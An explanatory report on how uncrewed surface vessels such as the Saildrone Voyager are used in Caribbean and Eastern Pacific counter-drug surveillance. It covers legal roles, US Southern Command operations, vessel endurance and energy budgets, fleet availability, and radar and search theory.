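# Autonomous and Robotic Vessels in Long-Duration Maritime Counter-Trafficking: Operation, Safety and Oversight

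## Who looks for smugglers at sea, and how uncrewed vessels joined the work

Maritime counter-trafficking is the work of finding boats that carry illegal drugs, following them and stopping them before the cargo reaches land. Crewed ships and patrol aircraft have done this for decades in the Caribbean Sea and the Eastern Pacific. In September 2023 the US Navy began to add uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which are controlled by software, a remote operator or both. The first in regular use there was the Voyager, a 33-foot craft from the Californian company Saildrone that can stay on station for months. It carries no boarding party and only gathers information on which boats are in an area and what they are doing, knowledge that navies call maritime domain awareness.

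### The routes, the boats and the size of the sea

Most of the cargo is cocaine moving north from South America. *US, Partners Seize Nearly 1,500 Pounds Of Cocaine In The Caribbean* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the White House described the Caribbean as a "critical transshipment zone", with thousands of islands where smugglers can hide. Official accounts most often mention the go-fast, a small open boat with powerful outboard engines. A low-profile vessel, often called a semi-submersible, floats with very little hull above the water, which makes it hard for a lookout or radar to detect. Some groups use craft that submerge completely.

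Distances are longer on the Pacific side, and smugglers refuel on the way. US Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), the military command for Central and South America and the Caribbean, announced in *Interdiction of Narco-Terrorist Refueling Vessel, Sept. 5, 2026* (2026) that its forces had stopped a floating fuel station made up of several vessels.

Pressure on one route moves traffic to another. In AP's *US Coast Guard ramps up presence in Puerto Rico* (2026), Admiral Kevin Lunday, who commands the Coast Guard, compared the effect to squeezing a balloon: the flow from Venezuela had dropped significantly during the year, but smugglers kept trying the southern approaches to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Some traffic has also shifted away from small boats, and vessels that watch for small boats are no help against it. Experts cited in the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear*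 (2026), a quarterly report to Congress, described a shift to land routes through Central America and to container ships, where cocaine travels among legal goods.

There are also few ships for the area they have to patrol. The Caribbean alone covers about 2.75 million square kilometres, and the Pacific routes extend towards the Galápagos Islands, some 1,000 kilometres off Ecuador. The Coast Guard told the inspectors general that it kept about two cutters a day at sea across both areas from April to June 2026, compared with an average of five in August and September 2025. If, for illustration, a cutter's crew noticed every small boat within 20 nautical miles, it could watch about 4,300 square kilometres. Two cutters in the Caribbean would then cover roughly 0.3 per cent of it, with none left for the Pacific. Aircraft can search a much larger area, but only for hours at a time.

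More cutters would help if they were fit to sail. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Dings Coast Guard FRC Program For Operational Shortcomings* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the 154-foot fast response cutters had missed their availability requirements in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. A sixth cutter of this class was due in Puerto Rico in December 2026. Coast Guard crews there also look for migrants and, since the summer of 2026, have done more work against illicit fuel shipments to Cuba.

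The shortage of ships makes the seizure figures hard to interpret. AP reported 14,500 kilograms of cocaine seized in fiscal year 2026, down from more than 38,500 the year before. These figures appear to cover only the Caribbean, since the Coast Guard told the inspectors general that it had seized nearly 21 tons from April to June alone. The drop could mean that less cocaine was moving by sea, that traffic had shifted elsewhere, or that fewer crews were looking.

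### From a cue to an arrest

The work begins with a cue, which is information about where to point a sensor or send a ship, such as an informant's tip about a departure. Detection follows when a sensor registers an object, which operators call a contact. They then track the contact by recording its position over time, and try to identify it, because most small boats in these waters have nothing to do with drugs. The last step is interdiction, in which a crew stops the vessel, boards and searches it, and seizes the cargo.

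Keeping track of a single suspect boat can take several aircraft, as a case from October 2026 shows. Joint Interagency Task Force South (JIATF South), the headquarters in Key West, Florida, that directs detection and monitoring, described the case in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *US Chopper Spots Speed Boat Carrying 4,000 Pounds of Cocaine* (2026). The crew of a US patrol aircraft detected a go-fast, and Costa Rica sent an interceptor boat towards it. The aircraft's crew handed the contact to a US Customs and Border Protection aircraft and returned to base, and the second crew later handed it to a third aircraft. Boats from partner countries then "reacquired" the go-fast, which suggests that it had been lost, and detained three people with 1,804 kilograms of cocaine. JIATF South did not say in the post what cue, if any, had sent the first aircraft to that area. In another case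 that month, the cue came from the Colombian Navy, which told French forces about a go-fast in the Caribbean. A French frigate intercepted it and seized about 917 pounds (416 kilograms), as Athrappully reported.

Using three aircraft in succession to watch one boat is expensive. Stubbs, in *Restoring America’s Maritime Dominance in the Western Hemisphere*, argues that maritime security in the region is a problem of persistence, not warfighting. On that view, time on station is scarce and firepower adds little. This is the strongest argument for a long-dwell USV, a slow vessel that stays out for weeks or months, mainly to observe. It can wait where no cutter is available, but it is too slow to chase a go-fast, so an aircraft or a faster boat has to take over the track before the contact disappears.

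Saildrone calls its vessels "both a deterrent and an alarm" (quoted in Barrett, 2026, *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role*). An alarm plainly has a place in the sequence. Deterrence is a larger claim and much harder to establish, since smugglers would have to know about the vessels and change their plans because of them.

### Who may watch and who may arrest

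US law divides this sequence between agencies. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1989, Congress made the Defense Department (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) the lead agency for detecting and monitoring drug shipments bound for the United States by air and sea. The rule is now in section 124 of title 10 of the US Code (10 U.S.C. 124). The department does this work in support of American and foreign law enforcement agencies. Under the same section, its personnel may intercept a vessel outside US land territory to identify it, communicate with it and direct it to a place that civilian officials have chosen, but this authority does not extend to arrest.

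Among the US armed services, the Coast Guard makes the arrests. MarineLink's *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics* explains that Congress set up the Coast Guard as both a military service and a civilian law enforcement agency, while the Posse Comitatus Act bars the other services from civilian law enforcement. Partner states also make arrests. *US forces help intercept boat carrying 5,826 pounds of marijuana* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that US patrol aircraft found two suspect boats in November 2026, and that Costa Rican crews intercepted one and Colombian crews the other.

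Joint Interagency Task Force South (JIATF South), part of US Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), directs the search for smugglers and passes information about suspect vessels to whoever can stop them. Its staff combine intelligence from US agencies and 19 partner nations. The organization grew out of a 1989 task force. A Coast Guard admiral has always led it, which the Lead Inspector General links to the Coast Guard's role in interdiction and arrest.

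The Navy's part falls to the 4th Fleet, SOUTHCOM's naval component, which is headquartered at Mayport, Florida. Stubbs notes that the fleet has no permanently assigned forces and works mainly as a coordinating headquarters. He would put the Coast Guard in charge of maritime security throughout the hemisphere, with the Navy in support. Because the 4th Fleet has no ships of its own, it has an obvious reason to take an interest in vessels that a contractor can supply and leave at sea for months.

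The division has become less clear since September 2025, when the US military began to attack suspected smuggling boats from the air. According to Athrappully's summary of the inspector general's report of 9 November 2026, US forces also carried out eight interdictions between July and September in which they took the crews off vessels linked to Los Choneros, an Ecuadorian criminal group, sank the vessels and transferred the crews to Ecuadorian authorities.

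### How far the vessels steer themselves

Official texts use terms for autonomy loosely. SOUTHCOM (2026) announced a new command for "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms" without defining any of these terms. For a boat at sea, the useful distinction is between what the person does and what the software does.

Under remote control, a person steers over a radio or satellite link. Under automatic navigation, a person sets the waypoints or patrol area, and software holds the course, corrects for wind and current, and may steer around obstacles. Under autonomous decision, the software also chooses what the boat should do, such as which of two contacts to follow or whether to leave its station and approach one of them. A single vessel may use all three at different times, for instance crossing open water on automatic navigation and entering harbour under remote control.

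Saildrone says its vessels navigate automatically between waypoints, within a corridor set by a person, while human pilots ashore supervise them. The Navy has given less detail. In its 2023 announcement, commercial operators launch the Voyagers and watchstanders at 4th Fleet receive the information. When the fleet announced small interceptor boats and uncrewed aircraft in 2025, it did not specify how much of the steering would be done by software. Neither announcement describes a vessel that decides for itself whom to pursue.

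### From Windward Stack to the first Southern Spear

The 4th Fleet had already combined crewed and uncrewed craft during UNITAS LXIV, a multinational exercise, but only for a short time. On 14 September 2023 operators began launching ten Voyagers from Key West for Operation Windward Stack. Captain David Fowler, who directed the fleet's operations centre, said the Navy would learn what the uncrewed vessels could do from day to day by coordinating them with crewed forces for many months.

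According to U.S. 4th Fleet (2023), the Voyagers were to detect and count whatever passed within range of their sensors, and staff would begin by testing how the information reached the fleet's command centre. The wider aim was a hybrid fleet of crewed and uncrewed ships and aircraft. The announcement does not mention drugs. It describes the region as a "permissive environment" for developing tactics, techniques and procedures (the agreed methods by which a force uses its equipment) against near-peer competitors, meaning rival states with comparable forces, so the Caribbean was partly a place to practise for operations elsewhere. Even so, the vessels took up counter-trafficking early. Barrett reports the company as saying that they have supported JIATF South and 4th Fleet since 2023.

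U.S. 4th Fleet's *Operation Southern Spear* (2025), dated 27 January, states the drug mission explicitly. Commander Foster Edwards, the fleet's hybrid fleet director, described the operation as a move from "short-duration experimentation into long-duration operations". It would use robotic and autonomous systems (RAS), the Navy's term for uncrewed vessels and aircraft and the software that runs them, to help detect and monitor illicit trafficking. The fleet planned to send long-dwell surface vessels, small interceptor boats and vertical take-off aircraft, and to link them with Coast Guard cutters at sea and the operations centres at Mayport and Key West.

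An interceptor USV is small and fast enough to close on a suspect boat, but it has far less endurance than a Voyager. In theory, the mixture made sense because each type could cover a weakness of another. The Navy still presented it as an open question, and the results were to help determine which combinations of crewed and uncrewed forces the work needed. Edwards also spoke of learning lessons for other theatres, so the experimental purpose of 2023 remained.

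### The second Southern Spear

Ten months later, on 13 November 2025, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a different operation under the same name. This Operation Southern Spear was the department's operation against drug cartels that the president had designated as terrorist organisations. The United States had begun to send large additional forces to the Caribbean in August and had carried out its first strike on a boat on 2 September. The operation's lead headquarters was Joint Task Force Southern Spear, a part of SOUTHCOM that, according to the Lead Inspector General, operated alongside JIATF South but separately from it.

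The January operation was a 4th Fleet project to find and follow smugglers with uncrewed craft, in support of the existing system of boardings and arrests. The November operation is a military campaign that includes lethal airstrikes. Readers of official documents need the date to know which operation is meant, and a statement about the vessels in the January operation is not evidence that they took part in the November one.

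For April to June 2026, SOUTHCOM's asset list for the campaign named eight ships, a squadron of P-8 patrol aircraft and a Marine unit, but no uncrewed vessel. The campaign may still have used information from uncrewed vessels. The list covers forces deployed in support of the operation, so a Voyager working for 4th Fleet or JIATF South might not appear on it.

### New commands in 2026

On 21 April 2026, SOUTHCOM's commander, Marine Corps General Francis Donovan, ordered the creation of the SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command to use uncrewed systems against threats that include trafficking networks, and to help in natural disasters. Its stated purposes also include greater lethality, and it joins a fleet arrangement that began as a surveillance experiment. In DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess*, a spokesperson described a phased build-up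 but gave no date for full operation. DefenseScoop expected the command's drones to support maritime patrol, interdiction and strikes. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Completes 68th Lethal Drug Boat Strike* describes aerial and surface drones for maritime domain awareness as part of the command's work.

On 4 August 2026 SOUTHCOM activated Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere under Major General Kevin Jarrard. SOUTHCOM's *U.S. Southern Command establishes Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere* (2026) describes it as the command's operational headquarters for the region, working with the 18 partner nations of the Americas Counter Cartel Coalition. Accounts differ on what it replaced. Navy Times' *SOUTHCOM replaces Southern Spear with Western Hemisphere task force targeting criminal networks* (2026) reports that it replaced Operation Southern Spear, although the spokesman quoted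 there called it "an evolution from" the operation. LatinNews' *Southcom launches regional task force* (2026) reports that it replaced the earlier task force. LatinNews' account fits later usage better, since the inspector general was still reporting on Operation Southern Spear in November.

The Navy awarded Saildrone a $16.3 million task order to extend its Voyagers' operations in the Caribbean and the Eastern Pacific, soon after the announcement that a Voyager had aided a cocaine seizure in October 2025. Seapower's *Saildrone Voyager Helps Navy Seize $81M in Cocaine* (2026), a company press release, places the vessels near Panama and the Galápagos.

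By early October the Autonomous Warfare Command had established its first presence at the US naval station at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Diario Las Américas reported that Donovan had overseen the first deployment of uncrewed systems there to support the new task force, as a first step towards a training and support centre. This command is separate from the similarly named national command, AUTOWARCOM. Hegseth unveiled AUTOWARCOM on 30 September 2026, and it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*.

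In an October interview for Breaking Defense, Donovan told Sanchez that autonomous systems were "not just for testing anymore". The seizures that JIATF South publicised that autumn suggest a more modest role for these systems, since the crews of patrol aircraft found the boats in the Costa Rican and Colombian cases above. Arrests and airstrikes both continued into the winter. On 30 November 2026 the US military blew up a boat in the Caribbean and killed six people, bringing the death toll to at least 246 by AP's count. The next day Lunday was in Puerto Rico, where the Coast Guard was preparing to add another cutter.

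## How an uncrewed vessel stays at sea for months

A cutter returns to port when it runs short of fuel or food, when something breaks, or when its crew is due a rest. A USV has no crew, so its time at sea depends on how much energy it can collect or carry, and on how long its parts last with nobody aboard to clean a fuel filter or reconnect a loose cable. The Saildrone Voyager is the best-documented example in counter-trafficking work, though most of the published figures come from its manufacturer.

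### Hull, wing and motor

According to Saildrone, the Voyager is 33 feet (10 metres) long, has a draught of 2 metres, travels at 5 knots and can operate for 100 days between service stops. Seemann Composites makes the hull in Mississippi, and Janicki Industries makes the wing and keel in Washington State (Saildrone, 2023). Saildrone fits the internal parts in Alameda, California.

The wing is a rigid structure 6 metres high that stands where a yacht has its mast and sails. Wind flowing past it produces thrust, much as air flowing past an aircraft's wing produces lift. Saildrone's vessels adjust the wing with a small tab on its tail, instead of the ropes and winches a yacht's crew would use. When the tab turns, the wind pushes the tail sideways and the whole wing pivots to a new angle to the wind. Moving the tab takes far less power than hauling a sail. A rudder steers the boat, and a heavy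 keel keeps it upright.

No sailing craft can head straight into the wind, and the wing gives no thrust in a calm. The Voyager has an electric motor for those conditions, which New Atlas' *Saildrone launches mid-sized Voyager USV for near-shore ocean mapping* lists at 4 kilowatts (kW). Solar panels and a diesel generator charge the batteries.

Published accounts differ on whether the Saildrone Voyager's main propulsion comes from its wing or its motor. In 2023 Saildrone described the vessel as powered mainly by wind and sun, with the motor for light winds and work near the shore. Its current specification lists the motor as primary and the wing as auxiliary. U.S. Coast Guard (2026) also described the motor as primary when it announced a Great Lakes deployment in May, but MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) described wind as primary in November.

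The Saildrone Voyager's stated endurance has also changed. A 2021 promotional article, Trajectory's *The Saildrone Voyager Can Provide Constant Protection At Sea*, gave it as up to 180 days at an average of up to seven knots. In pv magazine's *Ocean-going saildrones tap solar, wind for long-duration monitoring* (2025), a company spokesperson said that the Voyager typically works for three months before its generator needs more diesel. The spokesperson said the extra power runs equipment such as high-performance radar, and the propeller when winds are light or traffic is heavy. Fuel probably now limits endurance, because a surveillance vessel uses more energy than sun and wind can supply.

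### Sensors, computer and satellite link

The Voyager carries radar, cameras and underwater microphones for surveillance, according to Shephard's *Saildrone details ISR-focused 10m USV, Voyager*. It also has a transceiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system that larger ships must use to broadcast their identity and position. The transceiver receives other vessels' broadcasts and transmits the Voyager's own.

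Cameras produce far more data than a small boat can cheaply send by satellite, so much of the processing happens on board. Saildrone uses Jetson modules, compact computers made by NVIDIA, to run software that detects vessels in the images. A Saildrone vice president told NVIDIA that the modules' low power consumption was important for missions that run mainly on sun and wind. On-board processing also saves energy because a short report of a detected boat takes much less time to transmit than the images.

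The satellite link carries those reports ashore and brings back instructions. A poor link can make a working vessel hard to manage. *Multibeam Surveying with an Uncrewed Wind-Driven Platform* (Hoy, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened to the Surveyor, Saildrone's larger survey vessel, while it was mapping the seabed off Alaska's Aleutian Islands in 2022. The connection was so slow and unstable that staff ashore could not always tell what they had clicked. Some sonar settings stayed wrong for long periods, and some equipment failures went unnoticed. The presenters came from the US ocean agency NOAA, the sonar maker Kongsberg, a data-processing firm and Saildrone itself, and their account is unusually frank for people with a stake in the vessel. They expected a move to the Starlink satellite network to help.

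### An energy budget

Saildrone declined to give pv magazine details of its solar panels, so the energy budget below uses illustrative values: panels rated at 1 kW, the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, and a 20 per cent loss to heat, salt, poor angles and the wing's shadow.

| Illustrative item | Average power (watts) | Energy per day (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply from solar panels | 167 | 4.0 |
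| Radar | 100 | 2.4 |
| Cameras | 40 | 1.0 |
| Computer | 40 | 1.0 |
| Satellite link | 60 | 1.4 |
| Steering, navigation, AIS and lights | 60 | 1.4 |
| Total draw, motor off | 300 | 7.2 |
| Shortfall | 133 | 3.2 |

Even the solar figure may be too high. *The Wave Glider*, Liquid Robotics' product sheet for a small wave-propelled craft, lists solar panels rated at 192 watts but average continuous power of only 5 to 20 watts.

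The generator has to cover the daily shortfall of 3.2 kWh. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kWh of heat. If a small generator turns a quarter of that into electricity, it burns about 1.3 litres a day, or some 130 litres over 100 days, which a 33-foot boat can easily carry.

Running the motor for six hours a day at its full 4 kW would use 24 kWh daily, more than all the electronics use in three days. Over 100 days, that would take about 960 litres of diesel, weighing roughly 800 kilograms. Yet ASME's *Alone at Sea* describes the fuel load on Saildrone's larger vessels as very small. If so, a Voyager can run its motor hard only occasionally, however the specification describes it, and the wing must provide much of the propulsion on a long deployment.

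The specification also lists a peak payload power of 3.5 kW. Running at that level all day would take 84 kWh, 21 times the illustrative solar supply, so the figure makes sense only for short bursts or for periods when the generator is running.

Measurements from the Surveyor provide a check. Its survey equipment, made up of sonars and their electronics, drew a steady 2 kW, or 48 kWh a day, and the vessel burned an average of 35.5 litres of diesel per operational day. At the generator efficiency assumed above, this fuel would yield about 89 kWh, so the survey equipment would account for more than half of that energy. Hoy and colleagues reported that the vessel sometimes broke off its survey lines to charge but kept collecting data while it did so.

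Planners try to deal with power shortages before launch. For the Explorer, Saildrone's smallest model, which has no generator, engineers use historical sunlight data from NASA to calculate how much electricity the solar panels would yield along a proposed route. If the yield is too low, they can add panels, cut the power draw or choose another season. Fog reduced the solar supply on one such mission off San Francisco.

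At sea the remaining option is to switch equipment off, though steering, lights and AIS have to stay on. Suppose the generator in the illustrative budget fails. With no sun, a 10 kWh battery would run the full load for about 33 hours. To run on solar power alone, the boat could use its radar a third of the time and its cameras half the time, send reports in bursts that cut the satellite link to 20 watts, and slow its computer slightly. The draw would fall to about 163 watts, just under the solar supply. The vessel would stay afloat and in contact, but for two-thirds of the time it would have no radar to detect smugglers or help it avoid other ships.

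### What speed costs

In October and November 2020, the Coast Guard tested uncrewed vessels off the Hawaiian island of Oahu, mainly to see how well they could watch remote waters. Two of them showed the trade-off between endurance and speed. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *RDC concludes Low Cost Maritime Domain Awareness Pilot Study*, a Saildrone could work for up to a year without maintenance but was too slow to pursue anything. Watcher, a diesel and solar boat from Spatial Integration Systems, could stay out for only 30 days, but it could exceed 30 knots and be sent after a contact for better pictures. Scot Tripp, the project manager, suggested using the two together.

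The Saildrones off Hawaii were Explorers, and their month-long trial could not test the claim that they can stay at sea for a year. That claim does not apply to the Voyager, which has more equipment to run and needs diesel.

Higher speed reduces range mostly because of water resistance. For a hull that pushes through the water, as the Voyager's does, doubling the speed takes very roughly eight times the power. The trip then takes half as long, so the vessel uses about four times the energy per mile. For a hull of that length, resistance also rises steeply at around 7 or 8 knots. Fast boats get past this by lifting partly out of the water, which requires powerful engines and a light load. Fuel is heavy, so a vessel designed for both high speed and long range ends up much larger.

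Saildrone's Spectre is a much larger design. According to Marine Technology News' *Saildrone Introduces High-Endurance Anti-Submarine and Strike USV*, it is 52 metres long, weighs 250 tonnes and needs 5,000 horsepower of diesel engines to reach 27 knots. Its projected range at 25 knots is 3,280 nautical miles in flat water, which it would cover in about five and a half days. These are design figures, since the company planned the first sea trials for early 2027.

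If a Voyager follows a 25-knot go-fast smuggling boat at 5 knots, it falls another 20 nautical miles behind every hour. A 30-knot interceptor that starts 20 nautical miles behind the smugglers needs four hours and 120 nautical miles to catch up, unless it can cut across their course. An interceptor is therefore useful only if it starts fairly close or if something else can track the target during the chase.

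### Interceptors in service

U.S. 4th Fleet said the interceptor USVs in its 2025 plan would join its uncrewed operations in 2026, along with uncrewed aircraft and high-altitude balloons.

In 2026, the US Navy brought several Corsairs, autonomous vessels built by the American company Saronic, to the Panamax exercise in Panama. After the exercise ended in mid-August, the US and Panama agreed to keep them there for patrols with Panama's National Aeronaval Service. Colonel Ian Fletcher of the Autonomous Warfare Command said in Seapower's *Corsair Autonomous Surface Craft Help Patrol Panamanian Waters* (2026), reprinted from the Pentagon's news service, that their radar and electro-optical sensors (cameras and similar devices) provide many of the detection capabilities of a crewed patrol boat.

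The article calls the Corsair a "long-endurance" craft but gives no speed, range or days at sea. It describes the boats as helping Panamanian crews keep watch, while the crews carry out the interceptions. By this account, the Corsairs have so far done the surveillance work of a patrol boat, closer to shore than a Voyager usually operates, and there is no report of one chasing down a smuggler. Panama's harbours are near the routes the boats watch, which suits a craft that has to refuel often.

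Alternatively, a human operator can control the fast boat remotely. During the 2020 trial, the Coast Guard also ran the 29RDC, a 29-foot autonomous boat based on one of its standard response boats. Staff in New London, Connecticut, controlled it from 5,000 miles away over a mobile phone network, which works only near land.

Mixed teams have also operated in the Baltic Sea, where gCaptain reported that Voyagers detected contacts at long range and faster uncrewed vessels went to investigate. Tripp had proposed this division of labour. However, the targets included exercise forces playing the enemy and some large ships, which are easier to find than an open boat.

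### What wears out

In warm water, barnacles and weed start to grow on the hull within weeks, and the Caribbean is among the worst places for this fouling. The growth roughens the hull, so the boat needs more thrust to keep the same speed, and growth on underwater sensors can block or distort their readings. Wevolver's *Saildrone*, a third-party specification page, lists fouling as the main limit on mission length in the tropics and middle latitudes.

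Salt water corrodes connectors, leaks past seals and leaves dried salt on camera lenses. Bearings wear in the rudder, motor and wing, and a diesel generator adds oil, filters and moving parts that a purely solar vessel does not need. Some instruments drift, meaning their readings move slowly away from the true value while the instruments still seem to work. Drift is harder to catch than a breakdown because nobody is aboard to compare the readings with what they see.

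A storm can cause months' worth of wear in one night. During the Aleutian mission, the Surveyor met sustained winds of up to 58 knots and seas of 7.2 metres, and once rolled to 60 degrees. It survived and lost only 23 hours of survey time to Typhoon Merbok, the one major weather interruption. This is encouraging for the Voyager, but the Surveyor is twice as long, so the result may not carry over. Saildrone's claims about surviving hurricanes are based on the smaller Explorer, which has no generator.

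When something fails, staff ashore can restart software or switch a device off and on, but they cannot, for example, jiggle a cable, as Hoy and colleagues note. Builders therefore add spare systems and use simpler parts. An executive of Leidos, which built the much larger Navy prototype Seahawk, said engineers had reconfigured every mechanical and electrical system on it to run for months without maintenance, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*.

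There is less evidence from the Voyager itself. MarineLink reported that six Voyagers worked on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026, but not how often crews serviced them. Fresh water is also easier on a vessel than seawater, because it causes less corrosion and has no barnacles.

### How many vessels keep ten on station

Every vessel spends part of its time in transit, in maintenance or out of order. The share it spends on station and working is its availability, *a*. Keeping *n* vessels on station takes a fleet of about *n/a*.

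Transit can take up much of a deployment. The Surveyor took about a month to sail from San Francisco to Dutch Harbor, Alaska, and another month to return, so its roughly 51 days of survey work made up less than half of its time away. A Voyager makes shorter trips in the Caribbean, but at 5 knots a passage of 1,000 nautical miles, for example, would still take more than eight days.

Suppose, then, that a Voyager leaves port for 100 days, of which 16 go on the passage out and back, and then spends 20 days ashore for cleaning and repairs. It is on station for 84 days in every 120:

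*a* = 84/120 = 0.70

Keeping ten vessels on station would require a fleet of 10/0.70 = 14.3, rounded up to 15. If fouling or a failed part brings each vessel home after 60 days, with the same passage and time ashore, availability falls to 44/80 = 0.55 and the fleet grows to 19. Longer trips greatly reduce the number of vessels needed because the passage and repairs take the same time however long a vessel stays out.

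The formula gives an average, so a fleet sized by it will often fall short. If each of the 15 vessels is available 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, fewer than ten will be on station about 28 per cent of the time. Raising the fleet to 18 cuts that to about 6 per cent. Managers can reduce shortfalls further by staggering maintenance, but a hurricane or a shared software fault would put several vessels out of action at once, making shortfalls more frequent than calculated here.

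The required *n* depends on how much area each vessel's sensors can cover. In September 2023 JIATF South tested the Voyager's radar and other sensors near Key West, partly to learn how many vessels the fleet would need to cover a given area (U.S. 4th Fleet, *C4F's Hybrid Fleet Completes Target Detection Test*, 2023). For the counter-drug mission announced in 2025, Saildrone raised its contribution from 10 Voyagers to 20 and upgraded their sensors (Defense Daily, *Saildrone Deploys 20 USVs In SOUTHCOM Anti-Trafficking Op*). The number of vessels deployed is a poor measure of how much sea they watch, because 20 vessels would keep 14 on station at an availability of 0.70 but only 11 at 0.55.

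### Buying the watch without buying the boats

The Navy can leave this rotation to a contractor. Under a contractor-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the company keeps the vessels and the customer pays for their work. Saildrone's *The World’s Most Capable USVs* describes a "fully managed mission service" in which the company transports the vessels to the area, launches and recovers them, and delivers the data. On the Great Lakes, pilots in control centres across three time zones watched the vessels day and night. The customer says where it wants coverage, and its staff see the results on a web portal or in their own systems.

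The 4th Fleet therefore needs no new maintenance crews, spare parts or training course, and it can increase or end the service when a contract runs out. DroneLife reported that the current task order pays for operations through 2027. The company can also change sensors between deployments without waiting for the Navy to buy a new class of boat.

Government ownership also has advantages. With the 29RDC, Coast Guard members from junior boat drivers to senior officers learned what the boat could do by planning and running their own missions in real time. Tripp thought the best choice would depend on the type of vessel and its use. A slow boat that watches one area for months is easy to buy as a service. An interceptor is harder to buy this way because someone has to decide within minutes whether to send it after a particular boat, which is a difficult decision to leave to a contractor.

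The contract determines who pays for a breakdown. If the Navy pays only for days on station, the company loses money whenever a vessel sits in port, so it has a strong incentive to clean hulls on time and keep spares. If the fee is fixed, the Navy pays for the lost days. In either case, the company holds the records of fouling, failed parts and early returns. The Navy needs those records to work out the true value of *a*, so the contract has to require the company to provide them.

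## How sensors find a smuggling boat, and how often they are wrong

Ten vessels on station can monitor only the water within range of their sensors, and that range is short for a small open boat. A radar on a low mast may detect a large ship at 10 nautical miles or more but miss a go-fast at 3. The boat must be closer still before anyone can tell what kind it is from camera images. Identifying a smuggling boat is harder than detecting one, because nearly every small boat that a sensor detects in the Caribbean is there for a lawful reason.

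### What limits the range

A radar transmits short pulses of radio energy and listens for echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. Radar works at night and through haze, so a surveillance vessel relies on it for most of its searching. Its pulses travel in nearly straight lines, though, and the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. Under normal atmospheric conditions the radar horizon, in nautical miles, is about

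*R* = 2.2(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ is the height of the antenna above the water and *h*₂ the height of the target, both in metres.

Suppose a Voyager's radar sits 4 metres above the water, partway up its 6-metre wing. An open boat whose engines and crew stand 1 metre above the water comes over the radar's horizon at 2.2(√4 + √1) = 6.6 nautical miles. A low-profile vessel showing 25 centimetres of hull appears at 2.2(√4 + √0.25) = 5.5 nautical miles. *Radar Horizon Line of Sight*, RF Cafe's reference page for radio engineers, treats a rowboat as having no height, which would reduce the distance to 4.4 nautical miles. A cutter with its antenna at 16 metres would have the open boat above its horizon at 11 nautical miles, and an aircraft at 2,500 metres would at about 112. According to the same page, however, most aircraft radars lack the power to detect small surface objects that far away.

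A radar can detect a boat only if the boat is within the radar's horizon and returns an echo strong enough to register. The echo's strength depends on the boat's radar cross-section, an area that measures how much energy it reflects back. Ocean Navigator, a magazine for yacht crews, puts a person or a small inflatable at about 1 square metre, a typical pleasure boat at 5 and a large one at 10. A pleasure boat with a low-power radar will usually not detect another much more than a mile away, and a commercial ship will detect one at no more than four or five miles in good weather.

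Those distances are well inside the horizon. They shrink slowly as the target gets smaller, because in open space the returning energy falls with the fourth power of distance. A radar that just detects a 5-square-metre boat at 3 nautical miles would detect a 1-square-metre boat at about 2. Fibreglass reflects little, and much of a go-fast's echo comes from its engines, fuel drums and crew, while a low-profile vessel reflects even less.

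Waves reduce the range further in two ways. First, they hide the boat. When the crests stand a metre above the average sea level, they block 25 centimetres of hull from view much of the time, and the USV's antenna drops each time the vessel slides into a trough. Second, waves return their own echoes, called sea clutter. An operator or a program can suppress clutter by ignoring weak echoes, but this can also hide a small boat, whose echo is weak too.

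Tracking software has the same problem. A typical small-boat radar turns about 24 times a minute, and the software starts a track only after several echoes in a plausible sequence. If it requires three echoes in five turns, a boat that returns an echo on 80 per cent of turns meets the test 94 per cent of the time. A boat that returns an echo on only 25 per cent of turns meets it about 10 per cent of the time, so the software starts its track late and repeatedly loses it. If the designer relaxes the test, the software tracks more waves as if they were boats.

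Cameras can give some idea of what an object is, which radar does not. The detail they show depends on how many pixels the boat fills. On a camera with a 60-degree view spread over 3,840 pixels, a 10-metre boat seen side-on is about 20 pixels wide at 1 nautical mile and fewer than seven at 3. If the boat is 2.5 metres wide and heading straight at the camera, it is fewer than two pixels wide at 3 nautical miles. A lens with a narrower view gives more detail but has to be pointed at the boat, usually using radar. Thermal cameras help at night because a running engine is warmer than the sea. Rain, glare and dried salt on the lens degrade the images from all of these cameras.

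Radio receivers can detect a boat only if it is transmitting. AIS broadcasts include a ship's course and speed, and a receiver often picks them up from further away than radar can detect the ship. Other receivers can pick up signals from a marine radar, voice radio or satellite phone and estimate the direction they came from. If a smuggler switches everything off, underwater microphones may still pick up the engines.

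### Koopman's formula

A sensor's range does not by itself tell a commander the chance of finding a boat somewhere in a large area. Naval analysts have worked on that question since the Second World War, when B. O. Koopman developed the theory of search for the US Navy. U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), written for people who plan rescues, sets out his formula for a searcher who wanders through an area at random:

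*P* = 1 − exp(−*Wvt*/*A*)

*P* is the probability of detecting a target if it is in the area. *W* is the sweep width in nautical miles, *v* the searcher's speed in knots, *t* the search time in hours, and *A* the area in square nautical miles.

Sweep width depends on both a sensor's range and its reliability. An ideal sensor that detects every boat within 3 nautical miles on either side, and none beyond, has a sweep width of 6 nautical miles. A sensor that detects only half the boats within that range has a sweep width of 3 nautical miles. For a real sensor, analysts plot the chance of detection against the distance at which the target passes, and the sweep width is the area under that curve.

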